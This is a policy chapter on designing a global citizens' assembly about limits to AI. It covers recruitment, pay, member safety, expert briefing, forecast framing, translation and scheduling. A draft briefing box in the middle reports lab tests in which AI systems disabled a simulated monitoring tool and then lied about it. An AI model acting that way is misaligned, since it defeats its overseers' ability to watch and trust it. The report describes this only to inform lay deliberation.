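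For an assembly on limits to AI capabilities, a more useful question is "Should companies develop more powerful AI faster than now, at the same pace, more slowly, or not at all, or do you have no view?" It is close to what members will discuss, and it doesn't require them to predict anything. The "no view" answer matters most. If a survey shows that 40% of people have no view, 40% of the seats should go to people with no view, and hosts mustn't press them to pick a side. To set the targets, the organisers would need such a survey from a wide range of countries. They should first test the translations by asking people to explain the question in their own words.

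AI use should have a quota because it is easy to ask about and strongly affects who volunteers. Rough figures for Meta's 2023 poll suggest that Americans who had used a chatbot were about seven times as likely to take part as those who hadn't. Internet access should also have a quota, because roughly a quarter of humanity is offline. An online assembly will miss these people unless its organizers seek them out and their hosts provide a connection.

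Occupation is a weaker candidate for a quota. Some members in 2021 had several jobs, in the formal and informal economy, and would not have fitted one category. Apart from any seats reserved for data workers, the organisers could drop this quota and instead exclude executives, engineers and lobbyists of AI companies, along with staff of groups that campaign on AI. These people can appear as witnesses.

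### How to avoid a panel of enthusiasts

A quota for people who have never used a chatbot would still not recruit typical non-users, because its members would have volunteered for eleven weeks of video calls about AI. Most of the 2021 members joined because they wanted to understand climate change better, and several also mentioned the money. One host had advertised the assembly as a chance to take part "in a class in English with the best people", which would attract ambitious students of English and put off most other people.

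Hosts on an AI assembly should all use the same short invitation, starting with the time commitment, the pay and the practical help. The subject can come second, as long as candidates know it before they agree. If hosts note how many people lose interest at the word "AI", the organisers will have a rough measure of self-selection. Hosts should also ask everyone who refuses whether they have used an AI chatbot and whether they have a view on how fast AI should develop. Many won't answer, but even a few hundred replies would show how the people who refused differ from those who accepted.

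Repeated visits to the same randomly selected household also help, because people who are at home and willing to talk on the first visit are more likely to be retired or out of work. A second and third visit each take the host an evening, but they improve the sample more than adding five candidates who are easy to recruit.

### Pay

The 2021 organisers planned to pay each member $700 for 80 hours, out of a $3,500 grant to each host. They eventually paid $600 for 68 hours, which is almost the same hourly rate. Everyone got the same amount, on the principle that the assembly valued all members equally.

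Whether equal pay is fair depends on what the pay is for. For the 70 members who earned ten dollars a day or less, the $600 payment was at least two months' income, while a German on the minimum wage earns about as much in a week. But members who had to pay for a safe venue or a device kept less of it. One cluster facilitator agreed that equal pay was fair but added that "people don't necessarily live the same life". Curato and colleagues do not settle the question.

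The simplest solution is to pay everyone the same fee for their time and refund their costs separately. A fund of $300 per member for devices, travel, childcare and a quiet room would cost $30,000 for 100 members, and those who don't need it wouldn't draw on it. Scaling the fee to local wages would save money, but it would imply that a Chadian farmer's judgement is worth a fraction of a Belgian's.

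Large sums also put pressure on people. A member who could lose two months' income may not feel free to leave, or to annoy the host who pays them. Paying $30 after each of 20 sessions would reduce this pressure, and anyone who left early would keep what they had earned. Where possible, the money should go directly to the member, not through the host. In 2021, hosts had to send the organisers proof of payment, but some members still didn't get their stipend.

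### Consent and safety

All members of the 2021 assembly were supposed to sign a participation agreement. Before a meeting about a sensitive subject, members need to know who will record the sessions, who will see the recordings, and what happens to their words if they withdraw. A host should read the agreement aloud to anyone who can't read it, since about a third of the 2021 members had left school before age 12 or had never gone.

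The Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly* includes several precautions to protect members. Facilitators and notetakers kept their involvement and the content of the discussions confidential until the assembly had ended. At the first session, facilitators asked members not to take screenshots or photos, because some might wish to remain anonymous. But the organisers wanted hosts to supply portraits of the members and pictures of them taking part. They had also publicly streamed the lottery that selected locations, and 38 members were each the only one from their country or territory. For example, anyone who knew the location selected in Syria and the host's name could probably have found the Syrian member.

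Taking part could attract attention in other ways. Some members missed compulsory political party meetings that clashed with the sessions. A member in a conflict zone in Central Africa had the translator come to the house to avoid breaking a curfew. An assembly on AI would also discuss a subject that governments treat as a matter of national security. The 18 or so Chinese members would discuss limits on an industry their government is promoting, and the calls would be recorded.

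Some protections are cheap:

- The organisers publish each member's country or region but keep the exact point and the host's name private until the assembly is over, or for good if the member prefers.
- Members can use a false name, turn their camera off and decline all publicity without giving a reason.
- Voting is secret, and nobody publishes results for any group of fewer than ten members.
- A local lawyer and the host assess the risks before the host approaches anyone, and again before the recommendations come out.

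None of this protects people from a government that monitors their internet connection. If hosts can't recruit safely, the organisers should try another point in the same country and, if that fails too, leave the seats empty and say so in the final report. They shouldn't give the seats to exiles, who may know the country well but have different lives and usually different politics from the people who stayed. A government that permits the assembly may also want to vet the candidates, and 18 members picked by officials would damage the result more than 18 empty seats would.

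### Dropout

Only two of the 100 members dropped out in 2021, one after the opening session and the other at the end of October. That is very few for an unfamiliar process lasting eleven weeks. The pay and the hosts' personal support are probably the main reasons, though members who were friends of their host may also have stayed because of loyalty. If they did, stricter random recruitment will lead to more dropouts. Members who finished also didn't necessarily attend everything. Connections failed, and one host reported that a member had lost interest as schoolwork increased.

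An AI assembly should plan for perhaps ten departures. The second lottery can name a reserve for each seat, preferably someone from the same point with a similar profile. Reserves should replace members only during the first week or so, because later arrivals would have missed too much of the briefing. After that it is better to carry on with 95 people and report which groups have shrunk.

### What an auditor can check

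Outsiders can already check the 2021 location lottery, because its code is public. The weakest stage, the hosts' choice of candidates, needs a different kind of check. An independent auditor with access to the confidential records could do the following:

1. Phone 60 randomly chosen candidates, including people who didn't get a seat, and ask how they met the host. If hosts had improperly picked 5% of the pool from among their friends, the chance of finding no such case among 60 candidates would be less than 5%.
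2. Compare each host's list of drawn households with the people the host actually approached, and look at the refusals. A host with six acceptances and no refusals probably didn't ask strangers.
3. Check that the candidate file hasn't changed. Before the second lottery, the organisers publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered an entry.
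4. Run the selection software again on the same file and confirm every candidate's chance of a seat.
5. Watch the final draw. The organisers can turn the software's result into a numbered list of 1,000 valid panels, with some panels appearing more than once, and draw a number from 000 to 999 with lottery balls.
6. Ask every member directly, in their own language, whether the money has arrived.

The first two checks are the most valuable, and they have to start during recruitment. If the auditor finds in time that a host has recruited friends, the organisers can discard those candidates and send the host back with a new list of households.

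## Briefing members on advanced AI

Some members of an assembly on AI will use chatbots every day, and others will never have tried one. All of them need to learn enough within a few weeks to question experts. Organisers usually get evidence to members in four ways. An advisory committee decides what the subject covers and who should speak, a booklet gives everyone the same starting point, witnesses present evidence or describe their own experience, and members question them. The committee, which members rarely see at work, has the most influence because its choices shape the other three.

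### How the 2021 assembly briefed its members

The 2021 Global Assembly had a nine-person Knowledge and Wisdom Committee. Its chair was Robert Watson, a British atmospheric scientist who had chaired the international scientific panels on climate change and on biodiversity. The briefing booklet for members drew mainly on reports from those two panels and from UN institutions. Curato and colleagues found no major disagreement within the committee about the booklet.

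Of the 18 expert testimonies listed, ten were by men and eight by women. Most of the experts recorded theirs in advance, which helped members with poor connections but meant that nobody could interrupt. Members could question experts live only once, in a plenary session with Watson and Bonny Ibhawoh, a professor based in Canada. One member wanted to know why a speaker from the Cook Islands had talked only about women artisans, but no expert was there to answer, so the discussion went no further.

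The list also shows two weaknesses that the evaluators don't discuss. Five of the 18 testimonies came from members of the committee that was supposed to advise on whom to invite. Ten came after assembly members had approved the first version of their declaration at the end of October. Members could still amend it in December, but the text they took to Glasgow was based on the booklet and eight testimonies.

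One of those eight probably had a large effect. On 21 October, the day the drafting stage began, members heard from Jojo Mehta, who runs Stop Ecocide, a campaign to make severe environmental destruction a crime. The declaration then called for legal protection against ecocide. None of the other 17 testimonies was on this topic, so members heard no case against the law. The Global Assembly organisers called some presenters "speakers" and others "witnesses", but members couldn't use these labels to tell campaigners from academics, because Mehta and an economist from University College London were both witnesses.

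### Did the committee decide what members discussed?

Members hardly discussed some well-known views on climate change, such as degrowth (the idea that rich countries should produce and consume less instead of trying to grow) and the view that climate change isn't real or isn't urgent. The committee had left these views out too. It had decided to focus on what people could do in the next five years, not the next twenty, and preferred topics such as "reducing overconsumption" to degrowth.

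Curato and colleagues suggest that the committee's framing may partly explain the missing views, but they call this a conjecture. They are right to be cautious, because these views could have been missing without any influence from the committee. Support for degrowth may be rare, and a random group of 100 will often miss a view that only 1% of people hold. People who deny climate change are also less likely to volunteer for weeks of meetings about it, whatever the booklet contains. And most governments and newspapers treat climate change as a problem to solve within the existing economy, which could have influenced the committee and the members separately.

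The lack of discussion about adaptation is better evidence that the committee had an effect. Most of the members the evaluators interviewed had lived through severe effects of climate change, so one would expect them to discuss coping with floods and droughts. The committee had concentrated on cutting emissions, and the members said little about adaptation.

An assembly on AI could test for this kind of influence with little extra work. Suppose it has 20 discussion groups and the committee has left out the view that the public should own the most capable AI systems. The organisers pick ten groups at random and add a page on this view to their booklets. If the view then comes up in eight of those ten groups but in only two of the others, the page very likely made a difference, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time. The other groups get the page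 after the session.

### Why AI is harder

Two reports would be the obvious basis for a booklet on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Forty scientists and other experts from all regions wrote the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which followed in July.

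However, the two reports are not independent. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the safety report, also co-chairs the UN panel. At least two other people worked on both, and the UN panel cites the safety report many times. If a booklet cited both reports for the same point, members would think two separate groups had reached it. Bengio has warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. But the safety report's contributors also include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are well known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", so the report is not one-sided.

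Both reports also have gaps. Bengio and colleagues narrowed theirs to risks from the most capable systems and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The UN panel covers several of these but not military AI, which the General Assembly excluded from its mandate. An assembly that relied on these reports could neglect military AI, much as the 2021 assembly neglected adaptation.

Much of the evidence on advanced AI comes from companies with a stake in what it shows. The United Nations panel finds that AI companies largely design the methods for testing the safety of their own systems, and that government experts mainly see the test data the companies choose to share. Climate scientists, by contrast, can measure temperatures without relying on oil companies. AI companies have reasons to play down risks, because regulation costs them money. They may also exaggerate risks, because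 warning that a system is dangerously capable is good advertising.

The evidence also comes mostly from rich, English-speaking countries. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages. A call-centre worker in Manila can learn little from either result about how AI might affect their own job.

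Briefing materials can also go out of date before organisers print them. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, write that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, agents would be completing tasks of between one and a half and four hours within a year. By December 2026, the leading systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

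Experts also disagree about how fast AI will improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter at 30%.

Experts who agree about how fast AI will improve can still disagree about the consequences. In a recent survey on American productivity described by the UN panel, economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and professional-level forecasters disagreed mostly about what would happen within a given scenario for AI progress, and little about which scenario to expect.

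Whether to pause development is partly a question of values. Two people may both think there is a 5% risk of catastrophe, and one may want to stop while the other wants to continue for the sake of new medicines. Experts can't settle that disagreement for them, so a booklet should separate what experts disagree about from what members have to decide.

### What lay panels on AI have managed so far

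Ordinary people can learn enough about AI to make sensible proposals. In the UK, the People's Panel on AI brought together 11 people chosen by lottery in the week of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The organisers took them to AI Fringe, a series of public talks and debates held alongside the summit, and arranged discussions with experts, rather than commissioning a special course. Members recommended a global body for AI governance that includes citizens, along with training and support for workers. This approach was cheap, but it meant that the people who planned AI Fringe chose most of the speakers.

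In 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium convened a panel of 60 randomly chosen people. They met over three weekends, heard from experts and discussed what they wanted from AI in Europe. They saw benefits in areas such as health care but wanted people to remain in control, and they asked for better public education about AI. Few politicians would object to these conclusions, most likely because the panel's question was so broad.

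The Snohomish County assembly in the United States advised the county government on its use of AI, and its members could check much of the evidence against their experience of dealing with the county. Members of a global assembly could not check evidence about losing control of an advanced AI system in this way, because nobody has experienced it.

None of these panels had a remit that depended on the disagreement over catastrophic risk. A global assembly on limits to AI capabilities would have to consider that disagreement, so its briefing would need much more care.

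### How wording changes a forecast

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and asked participants which of two programmes to adopt. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble, but only 22% did when the same result was described as 400 certain deaths. This is called a framing effect, and such effects are common in forecasts about AI.

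Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the researchers' median estimate was a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. When researchers in the 2023 survey were asked about machines that could take over every occupation, the date was 2116. The two 2023 dates should be close, because occupations consist of tasks. A briefing booklet that printed only one of them would make full automation look either about 20 or about 90 years away.

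The survey's best-known question asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Both figures are accurate, but a campaigner would quote the mean and an industry lobbyist would quote the median. One or two high answers can raise the mean far above the median. For example, if five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 53%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%.

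Other researchers in the survey were asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of humans being unable to control AI. Their median answer was higher, at 10%, even though this is only one way AI could cause such a disaster and so can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

The answer also depends on who is asked. At a public event on the subject at Harvard University, the mean answer before the discussion was 50.5%. Self-selection is a likely reason for the difference, according to the study, along with slightly different wording and two more years of AI progress. Organisers should remember this when looking for witnesses at such events.

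Many members will ask a chatbot about AI risk at home. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the researchers' question to 241 models from 33 developers. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates but widened their uncertainty ranges, mostly towards higher risk. A member might treat a chatbot's "10%" as a second opinion. Organisers can't prevent members from using chatbots, but they can explain that the models learned from texts that include the experts' own forecasts.

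For any forecast, the booklet should print the exact question, the year, who answered, the median and the spread. It should also state the probability both ways, for example as a 5% chance that something happens and a 95% chance that it doesn't.

### A half-page briefing on one disagreement

Whether people could lose control of AI is a good test case because the disagreement is real and directly relevant to limits on AI. The draft below uses the 2023 survey and the arguments that Bengio and colleagues describe.

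> **Could people lose control of AI?**
> *Version of 5 December 2026*
>
> AI systems can already do long tasks on a computer with little help. Some experts think future systems could escape human control for good, and that this could even lead to human extinction. In laboratory tests, researchers told AI systems to reach a goal "at all costs", and some systems switched off a simulated monitoring tool and then gave false answers about it. AI is improving quickly, and nobody has a reliable way to control very independent systems. Other experts think a disaster like this is very unlikely. They believe that AI will never have all the abilities it would need, or that people will notice dangerous behaviour and stop it. In tests, AI systems that behaved badly usually made basic mistakes or got caught. For people to lose control, an AI system would need the ability to escape, a tendency to try, and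 access to important computers or networks. In February 2026, an international report found that AI did not yet have the ability, but the evidence in that report is now a year old. Nobody knows how likely a loss of control is. In a 2023 survey, half of the AI researchers put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or less, but some put it much higher. There are no past cases to check these numbers against. AI companies, which make money from AI, did some of the tests, and some of the experts who warn about AI work for groups that raise money to reduce the danger. The question for you to decide is how sure we should be that AI is safe before companies make it more capable.

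A host could read this aloud in about two minutes. The worried experts come first here, so half the groups should get a version with the order reversed. Before printing, the organisers should ask someone from each side whether they would accept the summary of their view. They should also ask ten people who know nothing about AI to explain the page back.

### Ways to make the briefing fairer

The most promising remedy is to have opposing experts write a joint statement. Three people who fear a catastrophe and three who don't would set out the facts they agree on, where they differ and what evidence would change their minds. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics at about 0.1%. After weeks of discussion, neither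 group had changed its estimate much, but they understood better why they disagreed. A joint statement is therefore unlikely to produce a consensus, but it would save members from having to work out by themselves whether two witnesses disagree about the facts or just emphasise different ones.

Curato and colleagues recommend giving each discussion group a volunteer researcher who can look up answers and explain what the experts meant. The evidence is mainly that groups in 2021 had questions and nobody to answer them. Paying 20 researchers $25 an hour for a 68-hour assembly, plus the same number of hours for preparation, would cost $68,000. This is a lot of money, but it would probably be better spent on researchers than on more recorded talks. Researchers would bring their own opinions, so they should log each question and answer where all the groups and an outside checker can see them.

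Letting members choose some witnesses would reduce the committee's power. Some Australian citizens' juries ask members whom they would trust to inform them. No controlled comparisons seem to show that this changes the recommendations. Members can only name people they have heard of, which on AI would mean a few famous executives and scientists. It would work better if the committee offered 30 short profiles, grouped by viewpoint, and members picked six.

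Conflict-of-interest rules are necessary, but they should do more than require disclosure. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain and colleagues asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimate was too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the estimates got worse. The committee should therefore exclude people who own shares in AI companies or work for them, as well as staff of groups that campaign on AI. They can all appear as witnesses, preferably in the same session as someone who disagrees with them. Committee members shouldn't testify.

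The committee should also include people with diverse views. The 2021 committee had members from the UK, Mexico, Nepal, Bangladesh and Nigeria, but the evaluators found its discussions fairly uniform. For an assembly on AI, the organisers could list the main positions on catastrophic risk, jobs, rights and the pace of development, then fill the seats so that each position has at least one defender.

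Dated updates are easy to introduce and have precedents. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report could not keep up with the field. They published a first interim update, and the second, the November 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed soon after. The UN panel also plans shorter briefs between its reports, the first of which is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). These examples show that updates are feasible, but not that they help lay people. The organisers should issue updates every two weeks and mark what has changed. Because a company announcement on the last weekend could easily distract members from what they had learned, the organisers should stop issuing updates a week before the final vote, except to correct an error that affects a recommendation.

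Members also need practice in questioning evidence. Many members of the 2021 assembly saw it as a classroom, and one from Central Africa trusted only the experts and facilitators. An observer noted that nobody had clearly told members that experts' views could be disputed. Curato and colleagues recommend sessions in which members learn to scrutinise evidence, which some citizens' juries have tried, but they don't report how much difference these sessions made. For AI, a good exercise would be to ask three chatbots the same question in two wordings and compare the answers. Another would be to work out how the 5% and the 16.2% can both be true.

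A 68-hour assembly could reserve 20 hours for learning: four on the basics of AI, two on questioning evidence, five on testimony from pairs of witnesses who disagree, seven on questioning those witnesses, and two on the updates. Members would spend more time asking questions than hearing testimony. Members of the 2021 assembly had a single live session with two experts.

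## Translation, time zones and internet access

In 2021, 64% of the assembly's members needed a translator, and members spoke at least 13 languages. The organisers made English the "exchange language", so a remark in Hindi had to be translated into English before another translator could put it into Portuguese. If each translator kept 80% of the content, 64% of the original remark would remain after both translations.

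### How translation worked in 2021

Community hosts translated for their member or found someone who could. They also had to translate the written materials. The Global Assembly's terms of reference asked each host to gather at least 20 local people to translate them together and make them understandable in their community. Facilitators asked everyone to speak slowly and pause after one or two sentences. Notetakers used Miro, an online whiteboard, with automatic translation.

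The quality of translation varied a lot. Some translators explained the context well in addition to translating the words, while others struggled with technical terms. An observer for Curato and colleagues saw members talk for a long time before the translator summed up everything in one sentence, leaving out stories and nuance. Sometimes this was because time had run out or the member hadn't paused.

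Some translators also added their own views. A member in South Asia who understood Hindi noticed that the man translating for a Hindi speaker "used to give a different opinion". Facilitators were supposed to keep translators to their role, but a facilitator who doesn't speak Hindi can't tell when a translator changes what the speaker said.

Several members felt intimidated because they spoke no English, and said English speakers seemed more confident and dominated the conversation. The tasks could make this worse. On 16 November 2021, members had to compare the results of COP26 with their own declaration, using a spreadsheet with an automatic translation. An English-speaking member objected that the others should have had the text a day or two earlier. The facilitator gave the group more time and let members answer later on WhatsApp.

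Translation also uses up speaking time. If five people each speak for three minutes and three of them need a translator, the round takes 24 minutes instead of 15. If a facilitator gives everyone three minutes including translation, the translated members get about half as much time to speak. Facilitators should time only the member's own speech.

### Professional interpreters or groups that share a language

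Hiring professional interpreters would help, but they normally work in pairs because interpreting live for three hours is tiring. A pair for each of the 64 members over 68 hours, at $75 an hour per interpreter, would cost about $653,000. The earlier budget allowed $108,800 for one translator per member at $25 an hour. For some smaller languages, there may be no professionals to hire.

Plenaries are much cheaper to interpret than small groups because one pair of interpreters can serve everyone who speaks the same language. Thirteen pairs for 20 hours of plenary would cost $39,000. The organisers could then keep local translators for the small groups and train them. Two days of paid training for 64 people would cost about $26,000.

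The training would have to specify how much freedom translators have. Curato and colleagues want them to put members' statements in context instead of translating literally, and cite a theory of "political translation" in which translators step in when people are treated unequally. But a translator with that freedom can slip in an opinion. A simple rule would let translators add an explanation as long as they say it is their own.

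The evaluators also suggest holding some sessions among people who speak the same or similar languages, with translation only for observers and for the conclusions that go to the plenary. This would work well in Spanish, Arabic or French, because a group could still include people from several countries. A Mandarin group would consist almost entirely of people from China, who would discuss limits on AI only with each other. Shared-language groups are therefore better for learning about AI than for negotiating recommendations. Using them for the 20 hours of learning would reduce the time members need a translator by up to 29%. Each group could send its questions and main disagreements to the others in writing, and professional translators would have a few days to translate them.

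### How good machine interpreting is

Software can now translate speech while someone is talking. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared five commercial products from February 2026 with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students at translating from English into Chinese. The material was about AI and consisted of a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Two expert raters counted errors of meaning and gave serious ones more weight.

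The best product beat 22 of the 26 people on the first half of the speech and 21 on the second. The best result on the interview beat only three people on the first half and ten on the second. When Amodei said that the "march" of progress had been constant, four of the five products mistook the word for the month of March. One product merged two speakers' words, "thank you for having me" and "Not at all", into thanks for not having to attend in person. Another mistook "engineering leads" for "leaks", so its output described an information leak at Anthropic.

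An assembly would be much more like the interview than the speech, and even harder for the software to translate. Both speakers had standard accents, and the sound went straight into the software, whereas assembly members would be talking on phones over bad connections. Better microphones would help only somewhat, because mishearing caused just 18% of the best product's serious errors in the first half of the interview. Ding trains interpreters and was one of the two raters, which may have biased the ratings, but the gap in the interview is too large for that to explain much of it. Newer products are probably better.

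Interpreters under pressure left things out, while the software kept nearly everything but made more errors. For an assembly, a fluent mistranslation is usually worse than an omission, because nobody knows to question it.

The software is much weaker for less widely spoken languages. In *NaijaS2ST*, Maltais, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested speech translation between English and Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Nigerian Pidgin, four languages with about 300 million speakers in total. One of the main open models, SeamlessM4T, can't produce speech in any of the four. After the researchers trained a version of it on about 55 hours of recorded Hausa, its score for translating Hausa speech into English text rose from 14.6 to 54.9. This suggests that a large part of the problem is a lack of recordings, which money could fix. But the speakers were reading news sentences aloud, which is easier to translate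 than an argument.

Written translation is more advanced, and *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025), a survey of the field, considers it fairly reliable. *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026) finds that most leading open models still do badly on African languages, but it introduces small models for 19 of them that outperform general models more than 30 times their size. Commercial chatbots are harder to judge because, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), nobody had previously compared several current ones on both Hausa and Fongbe, a language of Benin.

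When choosing a translation product, organisers would do better to have a bilingual person listen to it translate ten minutes of real conversation than to rely on its published score. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *EviSI* that the usual automatic scores, which were designed for written translation, may not distinguish a faithful rewording from a mistake.

Participatory projects have used machine translation for written text, with people checking the results. In a dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, the organisers translated prompts with Google Translate and had native speakers correct them. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) reports that the organisers told participants about the software and asked them to write clearly and concisely.

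Live translation software is probably most useful in an assembly as a check on the human translators. If a member spoke in Hindi and the software's English captions appeared next to the translator's English, a facilitator would notice when the translator reduced two minutes of speech to one sentence or added an opinion the member hadn't expressed. Members could also reread what someone had said. However, the software would send members' voices to a technology company, possibly one whose products they were discussing, unless organisers ran it on their own computers. They should do so where they can, and switch the software off if a member objects.

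### Translating "alignment" and "agent"

AI terms are hard to translate because many of them are ordinary words with a new meaning. The Spanish word for alignment, *alineación*, also means a football team's line-up, and *agente* can mean a police officer. In Chinese, a translator can call an AI agent *zhìnéngtǐ*, roughly "intelligent entity", or *dàilǐ*, which means a proxy or representative. Members who heard different words might start the discussion with different ideas of how independent these systems are.

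The organisers could write a glossary of about 30 terms, each in a sentence, and test it by translating it back. One person translates the sentence, and another, who hasn't seen the original and doesn't work on AI, puts it back into English. This is how two Spanish entries might turn out:

| English | Literal Spanish | Translated back | Better wording to translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company launched an agent that books flights. | La empresa lanzó un agente que reserva vuelos. | The company launched an agent who books flights. | The company launched an AI program that books flights by itself. |
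| The company has an alignment problem. | La empresa tiene un problema de alineación. | The company has a line-up problem. | The company can't get its AI to do what its makers intend. |

In the first example, the word "who" shows that the second translator imagined a travel agent. The second example also involves a political choice, because some people would call an AI aligned only if it did what was good for its users or for humanity. The committee that oversees the briefing therefore needs to approve the phrase "what its makers intend".

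Back-translation can miss terms that readers won't understand, because a translator who has read about AI will turn *alineación* back into "alignment" even if most Spanish speakers wouldn't understand it. The hosts' groups of local people could catch this by explaining each entry in their own words. If two translators each spend ten minutes per entry, 30 terms in 13 languages would take 130 hours and cost $3,250 at $25 an hour.

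### Finding a time to meet

In 2021, small groups met on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays in at least ten time slots, and everyone met on Saturdays from 12:00 to 15:00 UTC. The table shows when a three-hour session would start for four members in January.

| UTC | Los Angeles | Lagos | Delhi | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | 5 pm the day before | 2 am | 6:30 am | 9 am |
| 04:00 | 8 pm the day before | 5 am | 9:30 am | noon |
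| 12:00 | 4 am | 1 pm | 5:30 pm | 8 pm |
| 16:00 | 8 am | 5 pm | 9:30 pm | midnight |

No starting time keeps all four between 7 am and 10 pm. 12:00 UTC was a sensible choice because 77 of the 100 members lived in Asia or Africa, where it falls in the afternoon or evening. But the session is at an inconvenient hour for the same few people every week, including anyone in Fiji, where it would start at midnight. Organisers could put recorded talks in the first half, so that these members can watch them earlier and join late. Members in Fiji could instead watch the discussion the next day and send comments.

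The organisers mixed cultures within each small group but drew its members from nearby time zones, and the 2026 assembly also grouped people by time zone. Under this system, Americans and Chinese people would rarely talk in small groups, although an assembly on AI needs them to understand each other. Any two places on Earth share at least one three-hour slot between 7 am and 10 pm, so an assembly can solve this by bringing together two distant regions at a time. Members in Los Angeles and Shanghai could meet at 01:00 UTC on a Sunday, which is Saturday afternoon in California and Sunday morning in China. Three or four such sessions would let every group test its ideas on people from far away.

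The 2021 groups met between late afternoon and late evening, on the assumption that people are free after work. For some members, going out in the evening was dangerous or seen as improper. One member's translator came to the house because of a curfew. Curato and colleagues also describe a woman in South America who took a motorbike 12 kilometres to the next village for each session, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. In South Asia, a member's brother-in-law asked her husband why she was leaving her children and coming home so late.

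Evening sessions are also hard for people who start work early. Democracy Without Borders reports that Ahmad Marzuki, an Indonesian fisherman in the 2026 assembly, is at sea by 3 am most days. A session at the 2021 plenary hour would end at 10 pm where he lives. The organisers should select members first, then ask about their hours, and then form the groups. They should also keep the 2026 schedule of two meetings a week, down from as many as four in 2021.

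### Power cuts and borrowed devices

Most of the 2021 assembly members whom Curato and colleagues interviewed had trouble with their internet connection, and many had never used Zoom. Hosts lent them tablets, cameras and microphones and kept offices open late. One member in South Asia said the host connected everything, "and I just open my mouth to talk". Members without reliable electricity borrowed generators or travelled to another town, but some still dropped out of discussions when the connection failed.

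Group sessions will often be interrupted even if each connection is fairly reliable. If each of five members has a 10% chance of losing the connection during a session, at least one will drop out in 41% of sessions. If three translators connect from elsewhere with the same risk, this rises to 57%. Members and translators should sit together whenever possible, with a charged battery and a second SIM card from another network.

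Members who joined on a phone struggled with Miro, the online whiteboard, and some groups replaced it with simple slides. WhatsApp worked well for messages between sessions. But China blocks WhatsApp and Google's services, so an assembly with 18 Chinese members would need other tools or a host who can pass messages on. The safest substitutes are a printed booklet, an ordinary phone line into the meeting, and a host who reads the draft aloud and sends in the member's comments by text message. Everyone should be able to take part fully by voice alone, because otherwise the members with laptops will edit the text while the others listen.

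### Online, in person or in regional hubs

The 2021 assembly had little choice but to meet online because of the pandemic. Meeting online also saved money and reduced emissions. The next assembly could instead bring everyone to one city, or to about ten regional hubs linked by video. The estimates below assume ten days of meetings and 204 travellers: 100 members, 64 translators, and 40 facilitators and notetakers. All the prices are assumptions.

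| | Online | Ten regional hubs | One city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, hotel and visa per person | none | $1,400 | $3,500 |
| Travel in total | none | $285,600 | $714,000 |
| Venues or connection costs | $30,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| **Extra cost** | **$30,000** | **$335,600** | **$764,000** |
| Who is likely to miss out | People without power, a good connection or a safe place to talk | People who can't leave work or family | The same people, and those who can't get a passport or visa |

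Meeting in one city would solve the problems of time zones, power cuts and evening travel, and members could get to know each other over meals. But many farmers, carers and casual workers would be unable to take part, and governments could refuse to let people travel. Cutting the stay from twelve nights to five would reduce the travel bill by only about 30%, because flights are a large part of the cost.

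For an assembly on AI, the best compromise is probably for members to learn and discuss online, then meet in regional hubs for four days to draft the recommendations. On the same assumptions, this would cost about $200,000. Each hub should bring together people from several countries, and video sessions should connect distant hubs. Members who can't travel should be able to join from home with their host, and the organisers should count how many do. If most of them are women or farm workers, the hubs are excluding the people the lottery was meant to include.

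### Checks before the first session

The 2021 organisers tried out their methods in "Deliberation Labs" before the assembly. Curato and colleagues recommend testing the plan again once the members are known, so that it fits their circumstances. The following checks would take about two weeks:

1. **Translators.** Each member talks about AI for ten minutes through the translator. Another speaker of the language listens to the recording and notes what the translator left out or added.
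2. **Glossary.** Three local people explain every entry in their own words. If two of them misunderstand a term, the translators rewrite it.
3. **Captions.** A bilingual listener tests the software on that recording. If it reverses the meaning of even one important statement, the group does without captions in that language.
4. **Hours and journeys.** Members say privately which times are unsafe or impossible. Where a member has to travel, the host makes the same journey at the same hour.
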